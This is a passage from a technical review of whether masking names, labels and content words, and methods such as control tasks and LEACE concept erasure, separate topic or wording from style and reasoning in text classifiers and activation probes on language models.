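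Results on other datasets suggest otherwise. González Silot and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three COVID-19 tweet datasets and tested each one on all three, before and after removing the surface features and replacing the names. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training dataset | Tested on Constraint | Tested on CTF | Tested on COVID-19 Fake News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 98.50 → 96.95 | 31.49 → 54.00 | 55.04 → 58.98 |
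| CTF | 26.10 → 66.31 | 96.50 → 96.50 | 30.95 → 41.89 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | 25.37 → 66.71 | 54.16 → 52.93 | 99.14 → 90.29 |

Before the changes, the classifiers scored above 96 on their own datasets, but on the others they often scored below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. A classifier can score as low as 31 by giving nearly every tweet the same label, or by using features that indicate the wrong class in the new dataset. After the changes, scores on unfamiliar datasets rose by an average of 19.6 points, but most were still poor.

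González Silot and colleagues report the improvement as 65.78%, an average of relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. The average also mistakenly includes the rise from 30.95 to 41.89 as 1.29%, when it is about 35%.

The bigger difficulty is that the tests on other datasets combine two changes, removing links and similar features and replacing names. COVID-19 Fake News already lacked links, hashtags and user names, which its creators had removed, so for a classifier trained on it, the main change to the training text was replacing names. That classifier lost 8.9 points on its own dataset, gained 41.3 on Constraint and lost 1.2 on CTF. But González Silot and colleagues designed their method to clean the texts at prediction time too, so part of the gain on Constraint may have come from removing links and hashtags, which were absent from the classifier's training text.

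### The design of medical studies

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label articles by how researchers carried out a medical study, such as "randomised controlled trial". They used 61 labels and a dataset of 166,192 articles. They then trained a second version after replacing six kinds of term, including diseases, chemicals and places, with typed tags in a random half of the training articles. The labels are closer to reasoning style than those in the other studies because they describe a study's method rather than the topic indicated by its disease and drug names.

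On ordinary test articles, both versions had an F1 score of 0.668. Ming and colleagues then altered the test articles by replacing every term of those six kinds with another of the same kind, so colorectal cancer might become bladder cancer, and by randomly deleting, inserting or swapping some words. The F1 score fell to 0.573 for the original version and to 0.601 for the one trained with masking. The difference is small but clearly larger than chance would produce with 33,205 test articles. Masking helped more with some labels than with others. For randomised trials in humans, for example, it cut the loss in F1 from 0.192 to 0.101.

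These altered articles are an easier test than a real change of domain, because Ming and colleagues changed the same six kinds of term that they had masked in training. Articles from other journals or decades would differ in many more ways.

Masking every training article worked less well than masking half. The F1 score was 0.661 on the ordinary articles and 0.591 on the altered ones. Ming and colleagues think heavy masking removes useful cues. The classifier would also not have seen ordinary disease and drug names during fine-tuning, which may have made unmasked articles harder to classify.

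Some topical words are legitimate evidence of a study's design. "A 45-year-old man" suggests a report on a single patient, and a mention of pigs suggests a veterinary trial. Ming and colleagues also built a version that combined masking with a training method that penalises the model for representing an article's topic. This version missed a randomised trial on pigs that the original classifier had labelled correctly.

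The combined version was more likely to correct the original's mistakes when an article contained the name of the label, such as "cohort study". Some of its improvement may therefore come from relying more on an answer stated in the text. This is useful for a medical index, since the article's authors are describing their own method, but it would be leakage in a test of whether a classifier can recognise a method from the way a study proceeds.

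### Evasive answers by politicians

*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* found no benefit from masking. Its classifier labelled answers from interviews with United States presidents as clear replies, clear refusals to answer or ambivalent replies. The dataset's creators had noticed that classifiers did better on answers without named entities. They suggested that names require background knowledge that the answer doesn't supply, and called this the prior knowledge hypothesis.

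The KCLarity team trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, three times on each of three versions of the text. Its average macro-F1 was 0.585 with people's names visible, 0.570 with a single placeholder for all names and 0.566 with numbered placeholders. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.006 to 0.016, so the drops of 0.015 and 0.019 could easily be noise. The test set is also small, with 308 answers. Only 23 of them are clear refusals, but together they count as much toward macro-F1 as the 206 ambivalent replies.

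*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* gives several reasons why this result doesn't settle whether the classifier used prior knowledge. The mask covered people but not countries or organisations. The software that found the names made mistakes, and the method for matching different mentions of the same person was crude. The placeholders may also have removed useful information about who was being discussed, especially when every person had the same placeholder. The team did not test interviews with other speakers or from other sources, where masking might still help.

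Another reason to expect little effect is that the speaker's identity hardly predicts the label in this dataset. The four presidents have similar shares of clear, ambivalent and evasive answers, though Obama has somewhat more ambivalent ones. In a separate experiment with RoBERTa-large, keeping each president's answers together when dividing the data into training and validation sets lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with an ordinary split. The classifier may have learned something about individual speakers that masking names doesn't remove, but dividing the data by president also changes the topics and the number of examples in the training set.

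### What explains the differences

The table compares the five studies. It shows changes in accuracy for the court and fact-checking studies and changes in F1 for the others, all in points out of 100.

| Study | Masked words | Retraining | Change within the domain | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovcharov | Names of the labels | No | −1.1 to −15.6 (median model, by task) | Not tested |
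| Suntwal and colleagues | Names, deleted | Yes | −8.7 | −10.5 |
| Suntwal and colleagues | Names, typed tags | Yes | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| Suntwal and colleagues | Names, numbered typed tags | Yes | −0.8 | +12.2 |
| González Silot and colleagues | Names, links, hashtags, emoticons and user names | Yes | −8.9 to 0 | −1.2 to +41.3 |
| Ming and colleagues | Six kinds of topical term, in half of the training articles | Yes | 0 | +2.8 (altered articles) |
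| *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* | People's names | Yes | −1.5 and −1.9 | Not tested |

Retraining explains much of the difference within the domain. Ovcharov tested existing models, and most of them scored much lower because they had been using the label names. The retrained classifiers could switch to other cues in the same collection. After retraining, the classifier trained on Constraint lost only 1.6 points on its own dataset but gained 22.5 on CTF, which it could not have done if the original had relied on features that worked on both datasets.

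The masked words also differed in how much they revealed. A printed label was enough to classify 96% of the Dutch cases, while a president's name reveals very little about whether an answer is evasive. A classifier may not need even a revealing word if the text contains a substitute, as the French decisions evidently did. On FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, changing only the placeholder changed the loss from 0.8 to 7.8 points.

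Outside the training domain, the benefit of masking depends on how much the cues change in the new texts. Links and hashtags can be common among false tweets in one dataset and among true ones in another, so a classifier trained on one may do much better on the other if it ignores them. Ming and colleagues kept the same articles and changed mainly their terms, so most of the original cues remained and masking had less to correct.

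## Does an author's style survive when content words are masked?

The masks in these tests mostly covered names, printed labels and topical terms. Authorship researchers often go much further and mask almost every noun, verb and adjective, because they want to recognise a writer by habits that stay the same whatever the subject. Otherwise, if a columnist has written only about football, a classifier can attribute unsigned football articles to her without learning anything about how she writes, and it will probably fail when she writes about tax.

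Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2023) describes an experiment in which a Naive Bayes classifier identified fan fiction authors from three-character strings. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% when each author's test stories were set in a fictional world that none of that author's training stories used. Wegmann and colleagues found a similar weakness in a neural network trained to judge whether two Reddit texts had the same author. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a same-author pair above a different-author pair, was 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere in the data. The AUC was 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, and guessing would give 0.5.

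Using only function words, such as "the", "but" and "of", doesn't fully remove the effect of topic, even though these words occur in texts on every subject. Mikros and Argiri studied Greek newspaper articles on culture and politics by two journalists, and found significant topic effects in four of ten frequent function words. When they kept only 22 measures that were neutral between the topics, accuracy at predicting the topic dropped from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance, while accuracy at predicting the author dropped only from 96% to 93%. So these two journalists had habits that didn't depend on the subject, but the researchers had to select the measures carefully to isolate them.

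### Two masks applied to one sentence

Masking the text itself is more convenient because any classifier can then use the result. Halvani and Graner (2020) compared two such masks in *POSNoise*, and the sentence below is one of their examples.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | `Therefore we add another operator to erase this function.` |
| Text distortion, one symbol per word | `* we * another * to * this *.` |
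| Text distortion, one symbol per letter | `********* we *** another ******** to ***** this ********.` |
| POSNoise | `Therefore we Ø another # to Ø this #.` |

*Text distortion*, which Efstathios Stamatatos proposed in 2017, needs only a list of the *k* most frequent words in English. It keeps the punctuation and every word on the list, capitalized or not, and replaces every other word with one asterisk and every number with one hash sign. A second version uses one asterisk per letter and one hash sign per digit, so the length of each hidden word remains visible.

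*POSNoise*, Halvani and Graner's own method, chooses words by their grammatical role:

1. A tagger, a program that identifies parts of speech, labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.
2. The program keeps every word or phrase on a fixed list. The list contains function words, contractions, auxiliary verbs, verbs with little meaning of their own such as "get" and "take", general adverbs such as "almost", and linking phrases such as "in contrast".
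3. It replaces each remaining noun with #, each verb with Ø, each adjective with @, and each proper noun with §. Other adverbs, numerals and symbols have their own signs.
4. It keeps everything else, including punctuation, interjections such as "hmm", and numbers written out as words.

With the limit Halvani and Graner set, text distortion keeps only the 170 most frequent words, so it replaces "therefore" with an asterisk. But a writer may well favour "therefore" over "so" on any subject, and POSNoise keeps it. POSNoise also distinguishes a hidden verb from a hidden noun.

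When *k* is small, masking hides words like "therefore", but when it is large, words like "system", "data" and "information" stay visible. Halvani and Graner chose 170 because at that value the style-related words left unmasked outnumber the topic-related ones by the most. As they raised *k* from 100 to 1,000, accuracy at identifying authors generally rose, but so did the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted the topic of news articles and online questions. They take this as a sign that topic words produced the improvement. That is probably part of the explanation, but the added words may also include some that particular authors prefer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

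### Gains across topics, losses within them

Stamatatos tested text distortion on the Guardian corpus, which contains articles by 13 columnists. According to Wang, it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the test articles were on a different topic from the training articles, and from 39.4% to 58.9% when they were in a different genre. On CCAT-10, where the training and test texts share a topic, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%. One would expect this pattern if the masked words were mostly about the topic.

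Some of the gain may come from having fewer rare features. Markov and colleagues also tested authorship attribution across topics on Guardian articles, using short character sequences from texts with names and digits already replaced. When they ignored sequences that occurred fewer than 200 times, instead of fewer than 5, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 73.2% without any further masking. But rare sequences come largely from rare words, so a high threshold has an effect a little like masking.

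Stamatatos masks words regardless of their part of speech. Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What represents “style” in authorship attribution?*, masked one part of speech at a time. They used a language model that predicts each character from those before it. The table gives the model's accuracy, as Wang reports it.

| Test | No mask | Common nouns masked | Proper nouns masked |
|---|---|---|---|
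| Guardian, new topic | 70.41% | 69.10% | 80.30% |
| Guardian, new genre | 69.84% | not given | 82.56% |
| Film reviews, one domain | 64.77% | 50.47% | not given |

Masking proper nouns helped a great deal, and Sundararajan and Woodard recommend removing them completely when the subject changes. Similarly, Brad and colleagues found that neural networks trained to compare authors were biased towards named entities. Networks trained without those entities scored better and transferred better to posts from a dark-web forum.

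Masking common nouns gave less clear results. It lowered the score by 14.3 points on the film reviews, where a reviewer's favourite kind of film and favourite words for describing it stay the same between training and test. In the cross-topic Guardian test, it lowered the score by only 1.3 points. If common nouns reflected only topic, masking them should have raised the score there, as masking proper nouns did. Perhaps losing clues to the author roughly cancelled out the benefit of hiding the topic. Sundararajan and Woodard conclude that some common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs may help to identify an author.

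Masking content words probably removes some evidence of an author's style along with the topic. A writer who approves of something can call it "great", "good" or "terrific" in an article on any subject, so the choice can reveal the writer without revealing the topic. Someone writing about a cat has far fewer alternatives to "cat". POSNoise would mask both "terrific" and "cat" because both are content words.

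### What POSNoise gains and loses

Halvani and Graner tested POSNoise on authorship verification, which means deciding whether two sets of texts have the same author. They ran six existing verification methods on seven collections, including novels, scientific papers, chat logs and news articles. Half of the pairs in each collection had the same author, so guessing would be right half the time. The methods were more accurate with POSNoise than with text distortion in 34 of the 42 combinations of method and collection, by up to 10 percentage points.

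POSNoise did less well against unmasked text, as Wang points out. In Halvani and Graner's results, accuracy was lower with POSNoise than on the original texts in at least 23 of the 42 combinations and higher in at least 16. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, since the test sets had between 156 and 1,200 pairs.

Whether masking raised or lowered accuracy depended heavily on the method. The four methods that work on character sequences lost accuracy in at least 20 of their 28 comparisons, while the two that count frequent words gained accuracy in 11 of their 14. Those two ignore most content words, so masking removes little that they use. It probably also gives them new information, because # and Ø become very frequent "words" whose counts show how many nouns and verbs an author uses.

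All six methods lost accuracy on the chat logs, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Halvani and Graner describe these logs as full of slang and unusual abbreviations. If the tagger identifies a slang word as a noun, POSNoise replaces it with the same # it uses for other nouns, so a personal spelling habit can disappear along with the topic.

Besides deleting some of an author's style, POSNoise leaves some topic information in the text. A topic classifier given only function words still labelled 70% of BBC news articles correctly, and Halvani and Graner say that scores on POSNoise texts were comparable.

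### The topic confusion task

*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) presents a test that separates errors caused by topic from errors that occur because the classifier has learned too little about style. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. The test uses 508 Guardian articles by 13 columnists, each of whom had written on politics, society, the UK and the world.

Each run used 12 of the columnists, divided into two groups of six. In training, the classifier might get only politics articles from the first group and only society articles from the second. In testing, the groups swapped topics. A classifier that relies on topic will then attribute a society article by someone in the first group to someone in the second, a cross-group error. A classifier that ignores topic but can't distinguish similar writers will often choose the wrong person within the right group,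 a same-group error.

Poor style features also cause some cross-group errors. Each article has 11 wrong authors, five in the right group and six in the other. If mistakes about style were spread evenly among them, there would be 6/5, or 1.2, cross-group errors for every same-group error. A rough estimate of the errors due to topic is therefore

$$\text{topic errors} \approx \text{cross-group errors} - 1.2 \times \text{same-group errors}$$

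The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages. All figures are percentages of the test articles.

| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Estimated topic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |
| Word sequences after text distortion | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Character sequences | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
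| Character sequences after text distortion | 79.5 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| 371 measures of style | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 2.8 |
| BERT with only its final layer trained | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 23.1 |

Text distortion removed most of the estimated topic errors and left the same-group errors unchanged. This is the best evidence here that the mask mainly hid the subject and left enough information to tell similar writers apart. In contrast, the 371 measures of style got about as many articles right as unmasked word sequences did, but most of their errors came from capturing too little about the writers.

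Altakrori and colleagues also ran an ordinary test on a new topic, which did not show the effect of masking on word sequences. Accuracy was 77.7% without the mask and 77.9% with it. Topic words from the training articles are mostly useless in that test, because no author wrote about the new topic in training. In the topic confusion task, those words point to the wrong author, so a classifier that relies on them does much worse.

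BERT did badly on both tests. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that it may represent words such as "color" and "colour" as nearly identical, although the spelling helps identify the writer. They trained only a small final layer on top of BERT, using few articles, so its score is weak evidence about networks trained specifically to recognise authors.

### Masking for neural author representations

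Most recent systems train a network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar lists. A researcher can then search a large collection for texts whose lists resemble that of an anonymous text. Fixed masks mostly made these systems worse in the studies that Wang reviews.

When Fincke and Boschee (2024) masked content words by part of speech, the share of searches with a correct match in the top eight results fell from 22.5% to 19.9% if the match had to come from another genre, and from 57.0% to 45.9% when they tested each genre separately. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual system and measured recall, the proportion of matching texts it placed in the top eight. Recall was 22.60% without a mask, 19.14% with a part-of-speech mask, and 10.34% with a mask based on a list of very common words (stopwords). A learned mask raised recall slightly,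 to 24.66%. Kim and colleagues called the losses surprising and noted that fixed masks need good word lists or taggers for every language.

By contrast, Nini and colleagues (2026) combined POSNoise with a statistical model of each author's grammar, and accuracy improved on all 12 of their collections, by 0.5 to 8.0 points. Wang notes that gains tend to occur with simpler models tested on new topics, and losses with neural representations and fixed masks. But these studies also used different masks, texts and tasks. Nobody in Wang's survey has tested both kinds of model with both kinds of mask on the same texts, so we can't say which difference matters. Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the losses, since the ordinary sentences used to pre-train a network rarely look like "we Ø another #".

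In an earlier study of Amazon reviewers, Zhu and Jurgens (2021) trained a neural network to judge whether reviews had the same author. Its F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.786 when they masked the content words, and a model that received only the content words scored 0.795. Because either kind of word was nearly enough by itself, it is hard to credit one over the other. The content-word score may also reflect topic rather than style, since people who review one camera lens tend to review others.

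Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using parallel translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles. They first trained RoBERTa on passages selected so that content perfectly predicted the style label. It scored 94.9% on test passages where content still predicted the label and 55.3%, close to guessing, on passages where it didn't. When they instead selected training passages whose content didn't predict the label, RoBERTa scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. RoBERTa could therefore learn style from complete sentences, but it learned little of it when content also predicted the label. Selecting the training passages kept it from relying on content, which is the purpose of masking, without removing any words.

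### Authorial style and reasoning style

*Authorial style* is the set of choices in wording, grammar and punctuation that a writer repeats across texts. It differs from reasoning style. Justice Harwell wrote that "we may not enlarge it because the result seems harsh". Another judge might make the same argument in a different authorial style by writing that "a harsh result gives us no licence to enlarge it". One judge can also argue from the words of a rule in one case and from its purpose in the next, while favouring the same adverbs and placing commas the same way in both.

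Wang describes Jack Grieve's comparison of two opinion columnists who wrote for the same newspaper. One preferred narrative, with past events and recurring characters, and the other exposition, with many modified nouns. Function words alone separated them in much the same way as a detailed grammatical analysis did. Grieve argues that such methods detect the slightly different registers, or situational varieties of language, in which people write. If he is right, function words may partly reflect how a columnist makes a case, but they could equally reflect the columnist's idea of how a column should sound.

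A heavier mask could therefore make the test worse for the researcher with the judicial opinions. POSNoise would turn both "because the result seems harsh" and "because the text seems clear" into roughly "because the # Ø @". The first phrase gives a consequence as the reason and the second gives the wording of the rule, which is the difference between a purposive and a formalist argument. The masked versions show only that the judge gave a reason.

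POSNoise would keep many of the features that identify the judge, because Halvani and Graner designed it for recognising authors. In an experiment with eight Dutch students writing on fixed topics, Baayen and colleagues used 50 function words and eight punctuation marks to tell which of two students had written a text, and were right 88.1% of the time. A classifier that recognised the judges this way could score well on the invented collection without using names, citations or content words, and without learning anything about how anyone argues.

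## Do activation probes read wording or reasoning?

An activation probe trained on the invented collection could also identify the judges by their function words. In the published studies, wording accounts for much of what probes detect when they seem to recognise a kind of reasoning. Several probes do better than classifiers that use only words, but none of the comparisons shows that reasoning explains the difference.

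The most direct test would be to mask the names and citations, recompute the activations, and compare the probe's scores. No published study seems to have done this with a probe for reasoning style. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) comes fairly close. It trains probes to predict which answer option has a certain name or description after names are swapped, and tests them on names that never occurred in training. However, these probes locate names and don't classify arguments, so the best available evidence on reasoning comes from other checks on what a probe has learned.

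### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it can do this. One of their probes predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so "judge" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such a task, and the probe has to memorise words. The measure is

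$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second layer, but much less selective. A researcher who compared the layers by accuracy alone might therefore have picked the one that made words easier to memorise.

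Selectivity can mislead too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single tag, even though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in any real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the tag by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the same paper suggested the opposite.

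To test a probe meant to detect reasoning style, the researcher would assign random labels to judges rather than to words. Suppose she picks ten of the 20 judges at random, labels all their opinions "A", and labels the other judges' opinions "B". If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its ability to identify judges is enough to explain nearly all its success.

Drawing a random label for each opinion separately would not show whether the real probe used names or arguments. No probe can predict such labels on held-out texts, so the control score would be about 50% and selectivity about 42 points in either case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That conclusion is fair only if a probe could also use the suspected shortcut on the control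 task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper includes controls for this shortcut. One control task gives each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but destroys any other pattern.

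All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, so they had evidently learned something besides position. The average lead in AUROC, the ranking measure called AUC in authorship research, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The equivalent for judicial opinions is to shuffle the labels among each judge's own texts. This would work for the Supreme Court paragraphs that Thalken and colleagues studied, since one judge can write in both styles. In the invented collection, all of a judge's opinions have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and every probe would have a selectivity of about zero.

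### Removing a feature from the activations

A researcher can also try to remove a suspected cue from the activations. The simplest way is *residualising*, which means predicting the activations from the cue by linear regression and keeping only the part that the regression fails to predict. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give the formula

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(z - E[z])$$

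Here $x$ is a text's list of activations, $z$ is the cue written as numbers, and $E[z]$ is the average of $z$. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and cue, $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ is the covariance of the cue with itself, and the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. If the cue is the judge's identity, the formula subtracts the judge's average activations and adds the average for the whole collection. For example, if one activation averages 5 in Harwell's opinions and 2 overall, the researcher subtracts 3 from it in each of Harwell's opinions.

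Residualising requires the value of the cue for every text, including the test texts. LEACE, the main method that Belrose and colleagues developed, requires it only for the texts used to fit the method. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of the activations. From right to left, the formula centres the activations, rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and uses the matrix $P$ to select the directions that go with the cue. It then reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result. Belrose and colleagues prove that this prevents every linear classifier from detecting the cue while changing the activations as little as possible.

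That guarantee is limited because both methods work by making the average activations the same for every value of the cue. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a neural network may still recover the cue, and that a linear score can still be informative about it when measured by AUROC. For example, a linear score might be −1, −1 and 2 for three of Harwell's opinions and 0 for three of Crane's. Both judges' scores average 0, but Crane's opinion scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

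Residualising can even make a cue easier for a nonlinear classifier to find, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE. Suppose an activation is 1 in 20% of Harwell's opinions and in 80% of Crane's, and 0 in the rest, with equal numbers of opinions from each judge. Guessing the judge from this activation is right 80% of the time. After residualising, Harwell's values are 0.3 and 1.3 and Crane's are −0.3 and 0.7. Both judges now average 0.5, but they have no values in common, so a classifier that uses the exact value can identify the judge every time.

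### A perfect score on three kinds of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used residualising to question the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They used LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for induction, which generalises from observed cases. For abduction, or inference to the best explanation, they used αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

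Sahoo and colleagues recorded Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the kind of reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. A probe that predicted the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels were identical. The researchers then removed the variation in the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

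This conclusion does not follow. The deductive questions were exactly the LogiQA questions, so removing benchmark information from the activations also removes information about the reasoning label. If a model had an activation that was 1 for deduction and 0 for other reasoning, regardless of wording, residualising on the benchmark would make that activation constant. The probe would then fail even though the model had represented deduction perfectly.

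The same would happen with any activations. After residualising, all three classes have the same average activations, $m$. The probe multiplies a text's activations $x_i$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$ for each class, which gives three scores. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss that training minimises for a text of class $k$. For a logistic probe this loss is convex, so the average loss over a class can't be lower than the loss at the class's average activations. Each class contains a third of the $n$ texts, so

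$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{y_i}(W x_i + b) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \ell_k(W m + b)$$

where $y_i$ is the class of text *i*. The right side is the loss of a probe that gives every text the same scores, $Wm + b$. A probe with no weights at all can achieve that loss by using those scores as its constants. Non-zero weights therefore never help, and the usual penalty on large weights makes zero the only optimum. The trained probe ignores the activations, gives every text the same label, and is right a third of the time.

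In practice the averages are only nearly equal, because Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which slightly shrinks its predictions, and because each cross-validation run trains on four fifths of the texts. But we would still expect a score close to 33.3% whatever the model had represented. The score shows that this collection cannot separate format from reasoning, just as the invented collection cannot separate judges from arguments.

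Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal. They suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. That test would be more informative, but only about those two features.

Another of their results is probably a mistake. They report that a classifier given only the number of answer options scored 33.3%, and take this as confirmation that the number is an easy cue to exploit. But a classifier can score 33.3% by giving every question the same label. The αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so a classifier could label the two-option questions "abductive" and the four-option questions "deductive". Its accuracy would be

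$$\frac{250 + 250}{750} \approx 66.7\%$$

A logistic regression should have found this rule easily, though perhaps the program recorded the same number of options for every question. Either way, the probe had other cues, because its accuracy was still nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues used only the two four-option benchmarks. Those benchmarks differ in subject and vocabulary, and LogiQA questions come with a passage.

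Sahoo and colleagues also argue that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. They compared the model's activations for its written answers with its activations for descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above the chance rate of 33.3%, but with several hundred answers, a nine-point difference would rarely occur by chance. The answers may differ more than this crude measure can detect.

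In a further experiment, they steered the model as it retried questions it had got wrong, adding the difference between two classes' average activations to the model's own activations. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The experiment used at most 15 questions, too few to tell whether the direction mattered.

### Eight operations within one solution

A probe can't infer the label from the benchmark if the same text contains several kinds of reasoning. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to study the steps in language models' written solutions to mathematical problems. The researchers collected 500 to 700 correct solutions for each combination of three models and two datasets. GPT-5 divided the solutions into steps and labelled each with an operation, such as recalling a formula, deducing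 a conclusion, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. The main analysis covers eight operations.

For each operation, the probe has to distinguish that operation's steps from all other steps. The table gives the probe's average AUROC over the eight operations, along with two baselines. One baseline used only the step's position in the solution. The other, the *text-only baseline*, was a word-count classifier trained on the steps' text.

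| Model | Position only | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the probe beat guessing by 0.437 and word counts beat it by 0.349, which is 80% of the probe's advantage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 90%.

The probe's remaining advantage could come from word order and earlier text rather than reasoning. The baseline only counted the words in the step itself, ignoring their order, whereas attention gives the probe information about the text before the step. When Jeong and colleagues blocked attention from the first token of a step to the previous 30 tokens, the activations at that token matched the step's operation less well. A text classifier that used word order and the preceding text would be a fairer baseline.

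Jeong and colleagues also checked whether similar wording misled the probe. For a step *A*, they found a step *B* with similar wording but a different operation, and a step *C* with different wording but the same operation. If $s(x)$ is the probe's score for *A*'s operation, the comparison is

$$\Delta = |s(A) - s(B)| - |s(A) - s(C)|$$

which is positive when *A*'s score is closer to that of *C*. The median was positive for all eight operations, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only five. The exceptions were recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. Jeong and colleagues measured similarity by overall word counts, so two steps could count as different and still share a giveaway word such as "therefore".

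They therefore listed the words most typical of each operation and tested the probe on steps that contained words typical of a rival operation. The average AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a misleading word usually didn't change the result. But these steps may also have contained many words typical of their own operation, so a word-count classifier might do well too. Inserting cue words into unrelated text would be a more direct test.

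Digits can also reveal the operation, especially when it is arithmetic. In 49 steps where between half and three quarters of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols, the average AUROC for the five operations represented was 0.917. Arithmetic had the lowest, at 0.816, which suggests that the probe relied partly on the density of digits.

The probe trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions also reached an AUROC of 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.948 on MATH-500, two benchmarks absent from its training data, so it did not depend on quirks of the original problems. But Qwen3-8B also wrote the new solutions, and presumably used many of the same stock phrases.

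Factual errors hardly affected the probe. Its AUROC was 0.955 on steps containing an error and 0.971 on similar steps without one. Jeong and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents the type of operation partly independently of whether it performs the operation correctly. A probe that relied on wording would give the same result, because a wrong sum is worded like a correct one.

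To check that their method doesn't produce high scores regardless of the labels, they applied it to five functions of language in *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, including questions, assertions and speculation. The AUROC at the best layer was only 0.665, so the method doesn't always produce high scores, although these functions may also be harder to recognise from their wording.

GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text alone, so if it relied on words like "therefore", a probe that did the same would count as correct. Human annotators checked 84 steps, and GPT-5's label matched the majority's choice in 64 of them. Jeong and colleagues describe the labels as approximate and limited to the reasoning expressed in the text. A high score therefore shows that the activations contain something a reader could have learned from the text, but not that the model was carrying out the same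 operation internally.

This is less of a problem for a study of reasoning style, because how a text argues is a property of the text. The researcher with the judicial opinions would also need people or a language model to read and label the texts. She would still have to show that the probe had learned more than the words that go with each style.

### Queries with misleading words

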